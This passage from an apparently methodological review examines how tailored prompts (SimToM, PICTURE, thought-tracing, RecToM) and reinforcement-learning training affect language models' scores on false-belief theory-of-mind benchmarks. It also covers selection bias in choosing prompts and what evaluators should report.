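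The last explanation is that models may already be reasoning in the baseline condition. Lennart Meincke and colleagues argued in a 2025 report that asking for a chain of thought is losing its value, partly because many newer models write out steps without being asked. That would make the two conditions more alike and bring the measured effect closer to zero, but it would not produce losses. It may well have affected the guessing game, whose standard prompt invites reflection. PERSO is less prone to this problem than most, because its prompt for mental states asks for only the letter of the answer. Under that stricter baseline, thinking still raised the 397B model's score on emotion by almost 8 points, but had no measurable effect on belief.

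## Tailored prompts and training as tests of untapped ability

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on ToMi's first-order false-belief questions with three prompts. GPT-4 got 2% right when it answered directly, 63% with a step-by-step prompt, and 95% with a prompt written for this kind of question. With the third prompt, it also got 92.5% of the true-belief controls right, so it had not just switched to always naming the object's original location.

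Elicitation is the search for a prompt or setting under which a model shows an ability it already has. The case for it is that a score shows only the least a model can do, provided that guessing and fixed habits can't explain the score. A low score with direct answering therefore doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

A higher score under a new prompt can mislead too, because the prompt may supply part of the answer. If the prompt includes the sentence "Sally did not see the move, so she thinks the marble is where she left it," any model that can copy a fact from a text will pass. Most tailored prompts give away less, but many provide rules about who knows what, or break the problem into steps that the model might not have found on its own.

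To tell the two apart, an experimenter can take the elements found only in the tailored prompt and add them one at a time to the plain step-by-step prompt. If the plain prompt scores as well as the tailored one once the rules are added, the rules explain the improvement. The improvement should also appear when true-belief and false-belief scores are taken together, and on stories the prompt wasn't written for.

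### Five ways to ask about Sally

The table applies five published methods to the Sally-Anne story. The outputs illustrate what a competent model would write.

| Method | What the model is asked | Output |
|---|---|---|
| SimToM | First call: "Which events does Sally know about?" Second call, with only those events: "You are Sally. Where is the marble?" | "Sally puts the marble in the basket. Sally leaves." Then: "Basket." |
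| PICTURE | "What events does and does not Sally know about?", plus an instruction to think step by step | "Sally knows she put the marble in the basket. She does not know that Anne moved it. Answer: basket." |
| Shoes-of-others prefilling | The usual question, but the experimenter writes the first words of the output: "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes." | "She left before Anne moved the marble, so she thinks it is in the basket." |
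| Thought-tracing | After each event: what did Sally perceive, what might she be thinking, and how well does each guess explain what she did? | A note after each event, such as "Sally believes the marble is in the basket", which the model reads before it gets the question |
| Recursive perspectives (RecToM) | For "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?": build Anne's view of the story, build Sally's view from Anne's, then ask where the marble is in that last view | "Basket." |

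### How much the rules contribute

SimToM takes its name from simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by imagining being in their place. For ToMi, Wilf and colleagues add three rules to the first call: characters know what they do, they know everything that happens in a room while they are in it, and they don't know what happens there after they leave. The table gives accuracy on false-belief questions, then on true-belief questions.

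| Model | Direct | Step by step | Step by step, with the rules | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.3 / 50.8 | 24.0 / 58.8 | – | 40.0 / 46.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.3 / 50.3 | 16.5 / 63.5 | – | 35.5 / 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.3 / 54.3 | 34.0 / 77.5 | 78.8 / 48.0 | 81.0 / 51.0 |
| GPT-4 | 25.5 / 90.8 | 74.3 / 61.8 | – | 87.8 / 81.8 |

For GPT-3.5, SimToM beats the plain step-by-step prompt by 47 points on false beliefs. The lead shrinks to about 2 points when the step-by-step prompt contains the same rules as SimToM. Over true and false beliefs together, the lead is then 2.6 points, which could easily be chance (z of about 1.1). Wilf and colleagues write that adding the rules makes no difference to the baselines, which is roughly true of direct answering but clearly wrong for chain-of-thought prompting.

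GPT-4's improvement is more convincing because SimToM raised its accuracy on both kinds of question. But Wilf and colleagues did not test GPT-4 with the rules alone, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the rules. The Llama models often declined to answer, which can lower a score well below the 50% expected from guessing.

The BigToM version of the prompt reveals more of the solution. It tells the model to check whether the last sentence states that the character notices the change and, if not, to delete everything from the change onwards. All BigToM stories have this structure, so the prompt contains most of the solution. The 7B Llama's score on BigToM's false-belief questions rose from 47.5% to 70.5%, while its score on true-belief questions fell from 59.8% to 44.0%.

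When people did the filtering instead, GPT-3.5 answered 96% of the false-belief questions correctly on both benchmarks. Wilf and colleagues take this as a sign that today's models could nearly solve these benchmarks if they filtered as well as people do. But the people had done the hard part, because once they have removed every event that Sally missed, "Where does Sally think the marble is?" has the same answer as "Where is the marble?"

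Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, make a related objection to SimToM. They compare it to changing the word in a Stroop test, where a person sees "blue" written in red ink and has to name the ink color. If the word were "red", the test would be easy, but it would no longer contain the conflict it was designed to create. Their own method therefore lets the model see the whole story and asks it to write down what the character doesn't know.

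The objection is partly right. A model that filters a story by itself still has to work out who saw what, so SimToM does test that ability, but it no longer tests whether the model can keep the marble's real location out of an answer about Sally's belief.

PICTURE's prompts for ToMi and FANToM contain much the same rules as SimToM's. On ToMi's belief questions, GPT-3.5 averaged 57% with a plain step-by-step prompt, 63% with the rules added and 72% with PICTURE. Jeon and Lee replaced PICTURE's key question, which asks what the character does and doesn't know, with small talk ("It's a beautiful day") and left the rest of the prompt alone. Their totals imply that accuracy on belief questions fell back to about 63%. The rules therefore explain some of the improvement, but the key question adds about 9 points.

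The table shows results for FANToM's conversations, again with false beliefs first.

| Model | Direct | Step by step | SimToM | PICTURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.3 / 91.4 | 26.2 / 86.5 | 13.0 / 92.9 | 37.8 / 73.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 18.4 / 90.7 | 43.4 / 66.4 | 36.5 / 73.6 | 47.7 / 69.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10.8 / 96.1 | 49.1 / 77.2 | 27.0 / 91.8 | 58.1 / 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 / 89.0 | 76.8 / 85.4 | 79.6 / 84.5 | 91.5 / 79.6 |

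Compared with the step-by-step prompt, PICTURE raised the sum of the two accuracies by 8 to 9 points for the three stronger models. For the 7B model, the sum fell by almost 2 points because its gains on false beliefs were smaller than its losses on true ones. This pattern is consistent with PICTURE making the smallest model more likely to say that people don't know things, but no better at working out who does.

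For example, in one of the printed errors, Emma is in the lounge when Alexander moves some peas, and she leaves afterwards. GPT-3.5 wrote that she didn't know about the move "because she exited the lounge before it happened". Asking what Emma doesn't know may lead a model to name something she does know.

Still, the written steps were usually right. Jeon and Lee checked GPT-3.5's reasoning on 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. With SimToM, the model treated an event the character knew about as unknown to them in 30% of cases, and an event they didn't know about as known in 18%. With PICTURE, it made these mistakes in 6% and 2% of cases. A similar check on true-belief questions would be more informative, since those are the questions a model gets wrong when it attributes too much ignorance to the character.

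### Prompts without rules

The only information the shoes-of-others phrase gives a model is the character's name, which is already in the question. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, tested the phrase on ToMATO and ToMBench. They used prefilling, in which the phrase is put at the start of the model's output and the model continues from there. The figures are accuracies averaged over five kinds of first-order mental state, with ToMATO listed first.

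| Model | Direct | Step-by-step prompt | "Let's think step-by-step" prefilled | Shoes phrase prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.5 / 49.3 | 67.2 / 50.7 | 65.1 / 48.1 | 67.6 / 52.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9 / 49.2 | 25.6 / 40.9 | 64.0 / 54.6 | 67.5 / 59.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.4 / 66.0 | 81.6 / 64.2 | 80.0 / 61.3 | 83.1 / 68.0 |

Llama 3 8B seems to gain most, but much of the change probably has little to do with perspective-taking. With the ordinary step-by-step prompt, it scored 25.6% on ToMATO, about the same as random guessing among four options. It scored 64.0% when the same instruction was given as a prefill. Moving one sentence is very unlikely to have changed the model's theory-of-mind ability that much, so the prompted version probably produced many answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

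In the fairest comparison, between the two prefills, the shoes phrase scores 2.5 to 6.7 points higher for all three models on both benchmarks. It beats direct answering by only about 2 points for the 70B model. Since the phrase contains no rules, these small improvements are better evidence of untapped ability than SimToM's large ones on BigToM.

Shinoda and colleagues also tried the prompt "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes", which leaves out the name. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ToMATO dropped from 62.8% to 29.4% with this prompt, and to 16.2% with another wording that left out the name. They conclude that the name is needed to guide the model's reasoning, but 16.2% is well below chance, so unreadable answers are again the more likely cause of the drop.

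Thought-tracing asks for much more work. For each event, the model first writes what the character perceived. It then writes four guesses about the character's thoughts and rates how likely each guess makes the character's next action. Suppose Sally walks to the basket, and the four guesses get ratings of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05. The effective number of guesses is

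1/(0.45² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.05²) ≈ 3.0.

If this number falls below 2, one guess dominates, and the method draws four new guesses from the old ones in proportion to their weights. The model then summarises the weighted guesses after each event. All of these steps happen before the model receives the question.

Kim and colleagues report that tracing helps every model on every benchmark, but in their results Llama falls from 47% to 44% on MMToM-QA. The improvement on the reworded ToMi is clear. The last column below gives the results when they removed the step about perception.

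| Model | Direct | Step by step | Thought-tracing | Tracing without perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.8 | 58.3 | 74.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.3 | 67.8 | 74.3 | – |

Without the perception step, accuracy fell almost exactly to the level of direct answering. Giving all four guesses equal weight lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. So on these stories, nearly all the benefit depends on writing down what the character saw. The models could evidently work out what a character had perceived, but they didn't do so reliably unless prompted. Tracing also improved the total score across true and false beliefs for all four models.

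### Building one view inside another

SimToM filters the story for one character, so on a second-order question the model must still work out another character's belief. With SimToM, GPT-3.5 answered 77% of ToMi's second-order false-belief questions correctly, but only 37.5% of the matching true-belief questions.

RecToM repeats the filtering for each person in the question. The model turns every event into a symbolic fact, such as "in(marble, basket)", and a program keeps the running record. The model then selects the parts of the record that the first character could observe and builds the second character's view from them. When a character can't see the room, their view stays at the last known state until they learn something new.

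Lei and colleagues compared RecToM with step-by-step prompting and SimToM on Hi-ToM. They did not include a direct-answering condition, so their results show only how much RecToM adds to ordinary written reasoning.

| Model | Step by step | SimToM | RecToM | RecToM, model does the program's updates | RecToM without the running record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8 | 89.8 | 100 | 100 | 93.0 |
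| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.3 | 91.3 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5 | 90.8 | 100 | 100 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 76.0 | 83.8 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 88.3 |

The outside program explains little of the improvement, because the models did nearly as well when they made its updates themselves. But they still had other help. The prompts state that everyone notices people entering and leaving, that a private message reaches only its listener, and that a public claim reaches everyone. The method also specifies whose view to build and in what order. These results show that current models can carry out every step of a fourth-order question, but not that they would find those steps unaided. Comparing the method with a plain prompt that includes the same observation rules would show how much the recursion itself adds.

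With GPT-5.4, RecToM also uses about eleven times as many tokens per question as the step-by-step prompt. A fair control would use the same number of tokens to generate several ordinary chains of thought and take the most common answer. When Wilf and colleagues tried this voting method with GPT-3.5 on ToMi, false-belief accuracy was 33.5%, almost the same as with one chain. GPT-5.4 might benefit more from the extra computation.

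Tailored prompts may no longer help on easier stories. On BigToM, SimToM did no better than the step-by-step prompt with any of the four models Lei and colleagues tested. With Gemma-4-26B, it lowered true-belief accuracy from 88.0% to 78.5%.

### Training that raises the score

Training changes the model, so a higher score afterwards doesn't show what it could do before. If training on one set of belief stories improved performance on quite different ones, that would at least suggest a general skill. Sarangi and Salam (2025) looked for this kind of transfer in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*.

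They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM (a set of stories generated to be difficult for models), individually and in every combination. The model had to write its reasoning before its answer. It earned 0.1 points for following the format and 1 point for a correct answer, so the reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

| Test | Direct, before training | Step by step, before training | After training |
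|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM, two options | 20.5 | 27.0 | 91.5 (trained on FANToM) |
| Hi-ToM | 40.6 | 44.4 | 82.9 (trained on Hi-ToM) |
| ExploreToM | 60.5 | 57.5 | 85.1 (trained on ExploreToM) |
| OpenToM | 55.3 | 59.2 | 56.9 to 61.8 (never trained on it) |
| FANToM, lists of names | 29.6 | 43.0 | 40.9 to 45.9 (never trained on this format) |

Training produced large improvements on the familiar sets and almost none on the others. The list questions are about the same conversations as the two-option questions, so a change of format alone was enough to remove the benefit. With about 600 OpenToM questions, the study could have missed an improvement of a few points, but not one anywhere near as large as those on the training sets.

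The FANToM result may also overstate what the model learned. Guessing between two options would score 50%, so a starting score of 27% means the model usually preferred the wrong one. Training may have reversed that preference, and separate scores for true and false beliefs would help show whether it did.

The Hi-ToM results by order of belief are the most revealing:

| Trained on | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
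|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (step by step) | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The model was trained on only the first three orders but did best on the fourth. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it was exploiting patterns in the templates, though they don't identify which patterns.

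One simple shortcut would have this effect. As in the kitchen story before Dan lied, the correct answer to a nested question is where the object was when someone named in the question first left. A model that ignored the names and always answered with where the object was when the first character left would be right whenever the question named that character. If a question names k of the five characters at random, this happens k/5 of the time, or 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for first- to fourth-order questions. The model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35.0%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8%, a similar rise. Hi-ToM's stories are also longer and include lies, so the match is only suggestive. But a model that had learned to follow each named person would not have become so much worse at first-order questions.

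In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), Yi-Long Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy at every model size they tested, from 0.5B to 7B parameters. The 7B model wrote clear reasoning steps that tracked characters' beliefs, while models of 3B or less wrote much shorter and less meaningful text but still scored well. Supervised training on correct answers alone often did as well as reinforcement learning or better.

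If a model can score high with a short, nearly empty reasoning trace or with none, a high score is poor evidence that it reached its answer by tracking beliefs. This also makes the chain-of-thought effect harder to interpret, because a model trained on belief stories may score higher in its reasoning mode by using a shortcut it learned in training, whatever it writes before the answer.

The two studies reached different results on whether a 7B model's skill transfers to new tests, possibly because some tests were more like the training stories than others. In Sarangi and Salam's own model, the skill transferred to a new order of Hi-ToM question but not to OpenToM.

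### Choosing among prompts

Researchers often try several prompts and report the best one. If they choose it by its score on the test questions, part of that score is luck.

Suppose a model would get 70% right in the long run with any of ten prompts. On a test of 200 questions, each measured score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points. If the ten scores vary independently, the highest will average about 75%, which is 1.54 standard errors above the true value. A researcher who reports only the highest score would therefore report an improvement of about 5 points that does not exist. Prompts tested on the same questions tend to fail on the same ones, which reduces the inflation to about 3.5 points if the correlation between the scores is 0.5.

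A held-out set removes this bias. The researcher picks the best prompt on 100 of the questions and reports its score on the other 100, where it will average 70%. The standard error rises to 4.6 points because fewer questions are scored. All questions about the same story should stay on the same side of the split, since they are not independent. Sarangi and Salam did something similar for training, using scores on separate validation questions to choose which saved version of each model to test.

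A fair comparison also needs as many direct prompts as chain-of-thought prompts. Comparing the best of ten chain-of-thought prompts with a single direct prompt would produce an apparent benefit even if reasoning didn't improve the answers.

Jeon and Lee tested six wordings of PICTURE's key question on ToMi, which gives an idea of the size of the problem. The wording used in their main results scored highest, at 77.5% over all questions, while the other five averaged 75.1%. They present this as a robustness check and don't say that they chose the wording for its score. Selection could not explain all of PICTURE's advantage over SimToM, because all six wordings scored higher than SimToM's 72.6%.

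### What an evaluator should report

A report on written reasoning should give results with and without it on the same questions, including how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. It should print every prompt in full, with any rules, worked examples and follow-up calls that extract the answer, and give the number of wordings the evaluator tried. It should also give the exact model version, the output limit and the average number of tokens in each condition.

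Unfinished and unreadable answers need their own counts, separated by type of question. Here is an invented example with 200 questions of each type:

| Outcome | False belief, direct | False belief, reasoning | True belief, direct | True belief, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 110 | 140 | 150 | 135 |
| Wrong | 85 | 40 | 48 | 45 |
| Unreadable | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cut off at the limit | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

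Accuracy over all 400 questions is 65.0% with direct answering and 68.8% with reasoning, a gain of 3.8 points. The reasoning score counts 36 unfinished answers as wrong. If all of them had been right, the gain would be 12.8 points. Excluding them from the reasoning score would give a gain of 10.5 points, which is too high if those questions were harder than the rest.

Reasoning also seems to lower accuracy on true beliefs by 7.5 points, but the limit cut off 9% of those answers, enough to account for the whole loss. Rerunning the 36 questions with a higher limit would test whether reasoning made the model worse at recognising true beliefs.
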